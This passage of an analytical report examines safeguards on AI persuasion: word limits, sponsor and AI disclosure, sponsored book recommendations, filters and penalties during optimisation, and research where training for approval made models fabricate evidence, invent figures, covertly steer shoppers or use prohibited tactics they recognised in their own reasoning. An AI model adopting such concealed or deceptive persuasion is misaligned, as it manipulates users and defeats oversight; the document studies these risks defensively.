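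One approach was to train the debaters, 43 of whom returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

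The other approach was to slow the AI to the debaters' pace. It normally wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second. The researchers gave it an average delay of 92 seconds and a target of 51 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Effect on opinions compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 pp |
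| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 pp |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Its conversations lasted 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 before, so people leaving early doesn't explain the drop. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them dropped by 7. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion. The experiment changed length and speed together, so the effect of each limit alone is unknown.

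The restriction was only partly effective as a safeguard. The unrestricted AI had moved opinions by about 14 points, and the restricted one still moved them by nearly 10. The limit removed the AI's advantage over expert debaters, but they are persuasive themselves. It might also affect actions less than opinions, because in the petition experiments facts were better at changing minds than at getting signatures. A practical question that could prompt action, such as "Which day suits you, and how will you get here?", fits easily into 51 words.

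A tight limit on length can also make a message less honest. An optimiser that had to shorten the clinic's flu message would keep whatever raised attendance and probably cut the warning about side effects first. The clinic could require certain facts in every message and lift the limit whenever a patient asks for more detail. Delaying replies is harder to justify when someone has a medical question, but it may give people time to think. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages gave participants less chance to find counterarguments. But the AI's effects didn't fade faster than those of the human persuaders, as they might have if this were the explanation.

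Enforcing the word limit was harder than it sounds. When the researchers asked for short messages, some models kept overshooting and others undershooting. They had to reset the requested length every day:

> next target = (desired average − share of sample collected × average so far) / (1 − share of sample collected)

If a model's messages had averaged 61 words halfway through the study, the researchers would ask for 41-word messages in the second half to bring the final average to 51. This suits an experiment, where only the average matters. A clinic that wants to protect each patient needs software that rejects any message over the limit.

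Even at human speed, an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, which no team of canvassers could do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how often people encounter persuasion may matter more than how persuasive each encounter is. Because the effects fade, a sponsor that wanted to sustain them would also have to contact people repeatedly. A limit on contacts would restrict that directly. However, the limit has to apply to the patient's total contacts across all campaigns. Otherwise, the clinic, her insurer and her employer could each send her two reminders a week without breaking the rules.

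## Disclosing the sponsor, the purpose and the AI author

A patient who gets reminders from her clinic, insurer and employer in the same week can judge them better if she knows who sent each one and what the sender hopes to gain. A disclosure rule adds a fourth constraint to the clinic's problem by requiring every message to include certain facts about itself. The rule lists these facts in advance, so the clinic doesn't have to guess which ones a patient would want before deciding, as it does under the candour rule.

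### Five things to disclose

| What the sponsor discloses | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | Ask for a person, check facts that perhaps nobody has read, and stop worrying about offending the writer |
| Who paid for it | Look up the sponsor, consider its record and complain to it |
| What action it wants | Decide about that action directly, and expect arguments that favour it |
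| What the sponsor gains | Judge how far self-interest may have shaped the advice, and ask someone with no stake |
| The terms of any payment to her | Work out whether she qualifies, what she must do and by when |

Suppose the local health authority pays the clinic $12 for each flu vaccination, and the clinic offers patients the $5 grocery voucher. One disclosure could cover all five points:

> "An AI system wrote this message for your clinic, which paid for it. We would like you to have a flu vaccination. The health authority pays us $12 for each one we give. The first 4,000 people who come by 30 November will get a $5 grocery voucher. Your care stays the same if you say no."

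That is 64 words, four times as long as the clinic's plain reminder. The AI agents in the prescription trials favoured short texts, so an optimiser would probably delete most of the disclosure unless a rule prevented this. The clinic could name the sponsor and the purpose in the text and link to the rest, but many patients would never open the link.

The limit of 4,000 vouchers is real, because the clinic has only $20,000. Stating the limit is honest but also gives patients a reason to hurry. To remove it, the clinic would have to cut each voucher to $2, which it could afford even if all 10,000 patients came.

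Even if the message about the widow's husband carried all five disclosures, she would not learn that a program had searched her records for a recent death. The clinic would also need to add a line about which of her data the model used.

### Labels that only say "AI"

The best-known estimate of how much disclosure weakens persuasion comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), in which Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or from human staff. When customers did not know they were talking to a bot, it sold as much as proficient staff did. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

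Newer experiments with written messages have found much smaller effects from disclosure. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test with over 1,500 Americans who read messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points. It made no difference whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, although most participants believed the label.

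*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a disclosure label in live conversation. In the study, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, but 98–99% of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI, so the label added almost no information.

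An AI label can change a conversation only by changing what people believe about their partner. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that varied this belief. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI because they thought it had either no real opinion or a fixed one. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports related experiments in which people were more open to opposing political views, and more willing to share them, when they believed the views came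 from an AI.

The results vary. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another experiment, on conspiracy theories, in which dialogue was about equally persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. Still, none of these newer results suggests that an AI label protects people from persuasion, and Tomaino's suggest it could occasionally make them easier to persuade.

The sales calls were older than the other experiments, and they also differed in that customers could hang up on the bot, while participants in experiments generally stay because they are paid. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of chat, and they acknowledge that their design can't show whether a disclosure would discourage people from starting. A clinic that labels its messages may therefore lose some readers at the first line, even if the label doesn't reduce the messages' influence on those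 who keep reading.

### Disclosing the goal

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions. They read on their card which position the chatbot would argue for, that it would use facts and evidence, and that it had instructions to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which card people had seen, so it behaved identically in all three groups. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in the third group, about half as much as in the other groups.

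People who had read the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They weren't detectably angrier. They also stayed slightly longer than people who saw no disclosure, so early departures don't explain the weaker effect. The estimated effect was weaker with disclosure on all 60 issues.

This is strong evidence that the card as a whole made the chatbot less persuasive, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the card's parts. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose is a good reason to distrust it. A clinic that gave its model no such instruction would have a less damaging card to show, and its messages might lose less of their persuasive effect. The experiment also measured opinions on issues chosen because people were easy to persuade on them, whereas a patient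 who already wants the vaccination and only needs help choosing a day has little to argue against.

*Just the Facts* (2026), by contrast, found that disclosure hardly reduced persuasion. An AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs, and one group was told beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference from the standard treatment was about 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. Among the other variations, only telling the AI not to use evidence and reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Perhaps people who know that someone is about to try to persuade them examine the case more closely, and are still persuaded if it is well supported. If so, disclosure would hinder an honest sponsor less than a dishonest one, as a safeguard should. But the two experiments also differed in subject and in what they disclosed,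 and nobody seems to have varied both disclosure and the strength of the evidence in one experiment.

Knowing about tailoring may make little difference either. In one test, GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for different personalities, such as outgoing or reserved people, and 471 participants rated them. One group learned that an AI had written the advertisements, and another also learned that it had tailored them to personality. Neither disclosure detectably weakened people's preference for advertisements that suited their own personality. However, each group had only about 157 people, and nobody had to buy a phone. Telling someone that some advertisements are written for outgoing people is also milder than telling her that a sentence was chosen because her husband died.

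A sponsor has little reason to volunteer a disclosure that might halve its influence, so the warning may have to come from somebody else, such as a phone company or a chatbot provider. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation, but went along with them less after a well-timed warning. People could also be taught about AI more generally, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even brief instruction helps. Neither approach would disclose the sponsor's financial interest to the recipient, such as how much a clinic earns from a patient's visit.

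### Sponsored books in a shopping chat

Concealed sponsorship is most profitable in advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured its effect on people's choices. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They treated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

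Five groups of people chose books under different conditions. The first group used a search page where sponsored books appeared first. The second used a chat where sponsored books also appeared first, with their original descriptions. For the third group, the chat model had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The fourth group used the same persuading model, but saw a warning that it would promote some books and a "Sponsored" label on each of those books. For the fifth group, the model had instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so.

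| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If participants had chosen at random, the figures in the first column would be about 20%. The detection score is the average share of sponsored books among the books each participant named as promoted, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuading model noticed any steering, as did 14.6% of those who talked to the concealing model. People who noticed could usually name the sponsored books.

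In *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) make a similar point about undisclosed advertisements in chatbot answers and report that many of their participants said the AI had affected their decisions.

The warning and labels in the book experiment lowered the share of participants choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the reported standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart. Labels may help somewhat, but even with a 12-point fall, nearly half the participants would have chosen a sponsored book.

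The conversations suggest why. The models wrote 67 more words on average when describing a sponsored book, and they described the others flatly or raised doubts about them. Disparaging the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored books did, though this is a correlation. The label marks a book as sponsored but doesn't disclose that a lukewarm sentence about another book is also part of the advertisement. The models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Outright false claims were rare, so only the fair-impression rule would cover most of this behaviour.

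Secrecy also reduced the sponsor's sales. A model that concealed its purpose sold fewer sponsored books than one that persuaded openly under a label (40.7% against 55.5%), because it did not use some of its most effective tactics. A disclosure rule would therefore not have to reduce a bookseller's sales if the alternative was persuasion discreet enough to escape notice.

After choosing, participants could swap the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models created genuine conviction. It seems safer to conclude that few participants cared much about the choice, since most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all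 three persuasion conditions. It fell just as much among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that they hadn't learned from the labels what they later thought relevant.

Shoppers who suspect a bias in an AI's recommendations can try to counter it by adding a request to their question. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested four such requests and reports that one of them, which asks for a table in about thirty tokens, defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve models. It probably works because a table gives every product the same columns, which leaves the model less room to write at length about one of them. The method only helps shoppers who know they have a reason to use it.

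### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The book experiment measured the effect of hidden persuasion in one short session. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed 3,160 people for much longer and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

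| Persuasion | Change in attitude | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden, over eight weeks | 0.034 SD | 1 pp |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 pp |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect. If the groups were similar in size, each had about a thousand people, which makes an effect of 0.034 standard deviations hard to tell from zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

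These results don't show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion, because the groups also differed in how much argument they received. The hidden chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. If the open conversation contained 20 arguments and the hidden chatbot made one in eight weeks, each open argument would have moved attitudes by 0.018 standard deviations and the hidden one by 0.034. Concealment would then have nearly doubled the effect of each argument, and the total effects would still match those observed. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect presumably had less time to fade.

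To isolate concealment, researchers would have to give two groups the same conversation and tell only one of them its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did roughly that, and disclosure halved the effect. Together, the experiments suggest that hiding the purpose makes each argument more persuasive, but a chatbot that must hide it gets few chances to argue. In the bookshop experiment, which fits this pattern, every participant had asked for a recommendation, so the concealing model could steer all of them.

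A small effect can still matter to a sponsor with a very large audience. By Kalla's estimates, the hidden chatbot would change as many minds as the open conversation if only about 5% of users were willing to have the open one. A company with a popular chatbot could use the hidden approach to reach the unwilling users without asking them.

### When the sponsor profits

The fourth line of the disclosure table may worry the clinic most, since patients could resent a reminder that earns it $12. Researchers at Warwick Business School tested this kind of reaction by asking nearly 5,000 people to rate their support for nudges at a university canteen on a seven-point scale. The university either made healthy meals the default or listed them first on the menu. In one version it acted only for the students' health. In another it also saved money, which it would use to raise administrative staff's pay.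 In a third it acted only to save money.

Profit reduced support somewhat, but people judged nudges that helped students more favourably than nudges that only saved money. Overall support for the mixed version remained good. The researchers had expected lower support, because earlier work on charity suggests that people sometimes dislike a good deed done for gain more than a purely selfish one.

They then added deception. The university talked about its duty to encourage healthy eating, while participants learned that its only aim was to save money. This cancelled the credit the university would have got for helping students. Similarly, the clinic will probably lose a little goodwill if it admits the $12, but it may lose much more if patients discover that it hid the money. However, participants in the experiment always knew about the deception. In practice a sponsor may expect not to be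 found out, so concern for its reputation is a weak substitute for a rule. The ratings also measure approval, not whether students ate the salad.

Disclosing persuasion by AI can damage a sponsor's reputation too. People who read the chatbot's instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured punishing it more heavily. The plain AI label had no such effect. The instructions included an order to conceal the goal, so some of this hostility may have been a response to deception, as in the canteen. An earlier paper, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), reported penalties in the US and the UK both for trying to persuade people and for using AI to do it.

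A real case of concealment drew a much stronger reaction. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 on Reddit's *r/ChangeMyView*, where people invite others to argue with them. Users and moderators objected to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The forum's users had come to have their minds changed, so they objected less to being persuaded than to not knowing who was persuading them.

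### The law and the labels in use

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This disclosure had the least effect in these experiments. The duty applies to a chatbot that answers patients' replies, but probably not to a one-way text drafted by a model, because the patient isn't interacting with the system. It doesn't require providers to disclose who paid for the chatbot or what it is meant to achieve. Article 5 can prohibit manipulative techniques, but only where significant harm is involved.

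Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, is a better model. Advertisers must label political advertisements as political and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to choose their audience, they must also explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. The widow would need this kind of disclosure, but the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots. For ordinary commerce, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 treats hiding a message's commercial purpose as misleading if this is likely to affect what a consumer buys.

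American law relies more on general rules against deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices, and the commission's endorsement guides call for clear disclosure of payments that an audience would not expect. California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. The law probably would not cover the clinic's bot, because a free flu vaccination is neither a purchase nor a vote. Political campaigns are a more pressing case. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, from CBS News, reports that they are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

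ChatGPT is the largest test of advertising inside a chatbot. OpenAI introduced advertisements there in February 2026, and by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Users of the free and Go plans may see advertisements, while subscribers to the Plus, Pro, business and education plans do not. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

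In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised that advertisements would be labelled as sponsored, kept visually separate from the answer and have no influence on it. OpenAI's help page adds that the advertisements run on different systems from the chat model and normally appear below the response, though a newer picture format is being tested during image generation. According to SEO Day's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), in June 2026 the company replaced the word "Sponsored" with "Ad" and moved the label from the top left of the advertising box to the right of each advertisement.

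If OpenAI keeps to this separation, its advertisements resemble the first two conditions of the book experiment more than the persuasive ones. Putting sponsored books first had little effect there as long as the model described all the books neutrally. This separation probably protects users better than any label because it removes the biased argument. Users can see where an advertisement appears, but they must trust OpenAI that it doesn't influence the answer.

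A newer product crosses that line with the user's knowledge. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by a business. These users know whose agent it is and choose to talk to it, but they are then in much the same position as the readers who talked to a persuading model under a "Sponsored" label, more than half of whom chose what it promoted. Users would learn more from a card quoting the agent's instructions, like the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested, than from the sponsor's name. But the sponsor would supply the card's text, so outsiders would have to check it.

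## Enforcing the constraints while the messages are being optimised

A card that quotes the model's instructions shows patients what the clinic asked for, but the model may write something else. The clinic therefore has to enforce its rules during optimisation, when each round rewards whatever raised attendance. It can do this at six points.

| Where the rule applies | What the clinic does | What this catches | What this misses |
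|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model not to invent deadlines | Violations the model would otherwise commit out of habit | Violations the model commits anyway, especially after further training for results |
| Training data | Trains the model on messages that follow the rules | Bad habits in messages that nobody will read | Situations unlike the examples |
| Available facts | Gives the model the vaccine leaflet and the appointment book, but no record of deaths | Use of private information | Invented facts, and true ones arranged to mislead |
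| Output filter | Has software compare each draft with the clinic's records | Wrong prices and dates, missing disclosures | Misleading impressions |
| Human approval | Has a nurse read each message before it goes out | Cruelty and odd implications that no rule mentions | Live conversations, and errors in a long, dull batch |
| Audit after sending | Reads a sample of sent messages and all complaints | Repeated contact and other patterns across messages | Harm already done, and problems too rare to appear in the sample |

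An instruction to be truthful would not have stopped the message about the widow's husband, because he had never missed a vaccination. Withholding the record of his death from the AI probably would have stopped it. A nurse would almost certainly have rejected the message, and an auditor could have found it only after the widow had read it.

Software can enforce the spending limit by stopping vouchers at $20,000, but the clinic may then break its promise to patients. If it has promised $10 to everyone who comes and 2,500 people come, it must either exceed the limit or leave 500 people unpaid. The clinic therefore has to state in the offer that only the first 2,000 people will be paid.

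Having a person approve each one-way message is affordable. Reading 10,000 tailored texts for 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, which costs about $1,250 at $15 an hour. But reviewers can reject the wrong messages. In the prescription trials, the partner rejected the only message that explicitly left the timing to the patient.

### How selection finds the filter's mistakes

Suppose the model writes 100 messages, 20 of which break a rule, and a filter catches 18 of those. Of the 82 messages left, 2 break a rule. If the clinic chose one of the 82 at random, it would have a 2.4% chance of sending a message that breaks a rule.

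But the clinic chooses the most effective message. Suppose the effects of clean messages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1, while violations have a mean of 6 and the same spread. The best of 80 clean messages will then raise attendance by about 6.4 points on average, and the better of the two violations by about 6.6. The chance that a violation wins is

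> P = ∫ 2 φ(*x* − 6) Φ(*x* − 6) Φ(*x* − 4)⁸⁰ d*x* ≈ 0.56

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The first part of the formula is the density of the better violation's effect at *x*, and the last part is the chance that all 80 clean messages have effects below *x*. The winner is therefore a violation slightly more than half the time.

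| Violations caught, out of 20 | Violations left | Chance of a violation, random choice | Chance of a violation, most effective message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 98% |
| 15 | 5 of 85 | 5.9% | 82% |
| 18 | 2 of 82 | 2.4% | 56% |
| 19 | 1 of 81 | 1.2% | 35% |
| 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 0% |

A filter with a 99% chance of catching each violation would still let a message that broke a rule win about 7% of the time. If the clinic ran ten rounds with fresh candidates, the chance that at least one winner broke a rule would be about 50%.

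The result depends heavily on how much better violations work. With two violations left, one would win 18% of the time if their advantage were 1 point instead of 2, and 2.4% of the time if they had no advantage. Instructions to use manipulative cues had no detectable effect on actions in Google DeepMind's experiments, so the advantage may often be small, but a loop that tries thousands of messages will tend to find the cases where it is large.

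The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows each message's true effect. If it divided its 10,000 patients among 82 messages, each would go to about 122 people, and chance would affect the results so much that a message that broke the constraints would rank first only about 7% of the time. More accurate testing would help the clinic find the best message, but would also make it more likely to choose a violation that its filter had missed.

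A second check is most useful on the top-ranked message. Suppose a nurse reads that message and moves to the next one if she rejects it. If she spots nine out of ten of the violations that the filter missed, the chance of sending a message that breaks the rules falls from 56% to about 7%, and she usually has to read only one or two messages. The chance will be higher if she tends to overlook the same violations as the filter.

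Removing both violations would reduce the winner's average effect only slightly, from about 6.9 points to 6.4, or about 44 fewer vaccinations among 10,000 patients.

### Hard rules and penalties

Under a hard rule, the clinic discards a message that breaks the rule, however well it works. Under a penalty, it keeps the message in the contest and deducts something from its score:

> score = rise in attendance − *λ* × number of violations

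If the penalty *λ* for dishonesty is 2 points, a message with a false deadline that raises attendance by 9 points scores 7, which is higher than the score of an honest message that raises it by 6.4. Whatever the size of the penalty, a dishonest message will outscore an honest one if it is effective enough.

In the earlier example, deducting 2 points would cancel the violations' average advantage, but with all 20 violations still in the contest, a violation would win 20% of the time. Deducting 4 points would reduce that to less than 1 in 1,000, so a large enough penalty works almost like a hard rule.

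Both methods work only on violations that the checker recognises. If it misses two of the 20, those two don't receive the 4-point penalty, and the chance that a violation wins rises back to about 56%.

A hard rule suits anything the clinic can look up, such as a price, a deadline or whether a patient has said no. A penalty makes more sense for matters of degree, such as length, where a slightly longer message may be worth sending if it explains the side effects better.

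### Training for applause

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for an audience makes models less honest. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. They then trained the model on the version most of the simulated people chose. In a second variant, they also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

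The paper's abstract gives these results:

| Task | Gain | Rise in unwanted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The gains are the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%. The 6.3% gain for sales therefore means that the trained model won about 56 contests in 100, not that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

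The increases on the right are relative, and some started from a very low level. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more per 1,000. The social media result is more serious, because the share of Qwen's posts that contained invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, about 31 more per 1,000.

Only the social media row shows a gain and the accompanying harms for the same model and training variant. In the sales row, the training variant that gained 6.3 points increased deception by 5.7%, while the one that increased deception by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. In the elections row, the gain comes from Llama and the increases come from Qwen. Llama's 4.9-point gain came with 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric.

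Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, but one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. A simulated customer who sees only two pitches cannot detect such inventions, so the training never penalised them.

Unwanted content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of content. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell by 28.9%. When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies, deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competition for approval can evidently erode honesty, but how much depends on the model and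 the audience.

The gains in sales carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, 38 participants chose the trained Llama's product description 56.2% of the time. They weren't asked whether the descriptions were accurate, so we can't tell from this how many false claims they would have believed.

A model's provider can also refuse to take part. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train its models further, rejected the researchers' election job as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media ones.

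### Instructions, examples and penalties under pressure

In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues compared several safeguards under similar pressure in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could treat any evidence not on it as fabricated.

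The researchers first rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for changing the juror's belief, measured from 0 to 1. Against a stubborn juror, who began at 0.1, training raised the average change from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. Fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the model to lie. The fabrication also carried over to conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which the model had not been trained on.

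Misrepresentation, fabrication and logical arguments were all among the strategies most closely associated with a change in belief, so honest methods could have earned a reward too. Because the reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, training could strengthen whichever one the model found first.

Wei and colleagues then tried to remove the violations while keeping the persuasion. The figures below show how much the number of prohibited strategies per trial fell for the smaller and larger prosecutor. The first three were measured before training for persuasion, and the last two after 200 rounds of it.

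| Safeguard | Reduction, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|
| Instructions listing permitted and prohibited strategies | 6.2% / 13.8% |
| Instructions and clean examples from the model itself | 19.2% / 27.2% |
| Instructions and clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 45.1% / 16.4% |
| Instructions and a penalty | 56.7% / 55.3% |
| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and a penalty | 72.1% / 60.5% |

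The first three safeguards wore off once training rewarded only persuasion, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples still used somewhat fewer prohibited strategies. In some cases the model correctly identified these strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its speech to the juror. A clinic that tests its instructions before optimisation begins could therefore get a reassuring result that no longer holds a few rounds later.

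The penalty's effect lasted because it changed what training rewarded, but the penalty also made the model less persuasive. With instructions and a penalty, the change in the juror's belief grew by only 26% to 27% during training. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised that growth to 31% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger one, perhaps because the examples gave it effective honest methods to build on.

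The penalty may have left a loophole. It deducted 0.3 for each kind of prohibited strategy found in a trial, so six fabrications drew the same deduction as one. Distortions such as fabrication and misrepresentation did prove harder to reduce than what the researchers call coercive strategies, a broad category that includes merely urging the juror to update his belief. A clinic using a penalty should apply it to every false claim.

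The same model judged violations during training, judged the final results and played the juror, so some of the apparent improvement may come from violations worded in ways it doesn't detect. An independent judge would give a better estimate of the real improvement.

Training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at telling real evidence from false, but it still used about as many prohibited strategies as before. Models trained only for persuasion became worse at recognising fabricated claims, and did even worse when asked during the trial than when asked separately. A clinic would do better to have a different model check each draft against the clinic's records, outside the conversation.

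### Checking explanations against verified facts

A sponsor can also restrict the facts a model is given. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write live explanations for products recommended to 529 people. Each participant stated their preferences, then made a hypothetical choice among four instant coffees or four hotels that matched them. Two of the four had a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key certificate.

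| How the explanation presented the attribute | Chose a sustainable option |
|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 51% |
| Stated plainly | 54% |
| Framed as a benefit, such as less landfill waste | 69% |
| Linked to what other customers had chosen | 67% |

Another model, GPT-5.2, later classified 99.2% of the environmental statements as supported by the verified attribute. Two researchers checked a sample of 59 statements and agreed almost completely with its classifications. The six unsupported statements all exaggerated a true fact, for example by changing "recyclable packaging" to packaging that "will be recycled rather than ending up in landfill".

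This result is reassuring about invented certificates, but the check covered only the environmental attribute. In the last row, the model also made claims about other people, such as that many guests booking nearby had picked a hotel because of its Green Key certificate. The prompt required a concrete observation about what similar guests "actually did" but included no data on what anyone had done, and the coffees and hotels appeared under fictional names. An explanation could therefore count as supported even if its most persuasive claim had no evidence.

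Plain disclosure had no detectable effect, so the part of the message that changed people's choices was also the part that was checked least. In this experiment, a sponsor could have dropped the invented customers and kept the benefit frame, which worked at least as well. A rule requiring a source for every claim would have to cover claims about popularity as well as claims about the product.

The check also came after the participants had made their choices, because the model wrote each explanation during the session, so it could not block any that failed. A shop that wanted to protect its customers would have to run the same check in the second or two before the text appeared.

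### A sales agent on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is the largest test of several safeguards together. It evaluated Javo, a sales agent run by the company Tannenbaum founded and heads as chief executive. He is the only author and reports no independent statistical review, registration or external ethics approval. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, a different agent based on GPT-5.2, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, visitors could also be assigned to human chat staff.

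Both AI agents had the same safeguards while they were running. They were instructed to state only facts from the site's data, and software checked prices, discounts and policy statements against that data before customers saw them. Both agents disclosed that they were AI. Javo had also been trained on 34,000 examples of following rules, such as handing over to a person on request and not offering unauthorised discounts.

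Human auditors reviewed 2,000 conversations from each agent, plus any flagged by a monitor or a complaint, without knowing which agent they were reading.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims, share of audited turns | 0.15% | 0.56% (GPT-5.2 agent) |
| False scarcity, false urgency or invented popularity, share of turns | 0.01% | 0.05% (GPT-5.2 agent) |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 (GPT-5.2 agent) |
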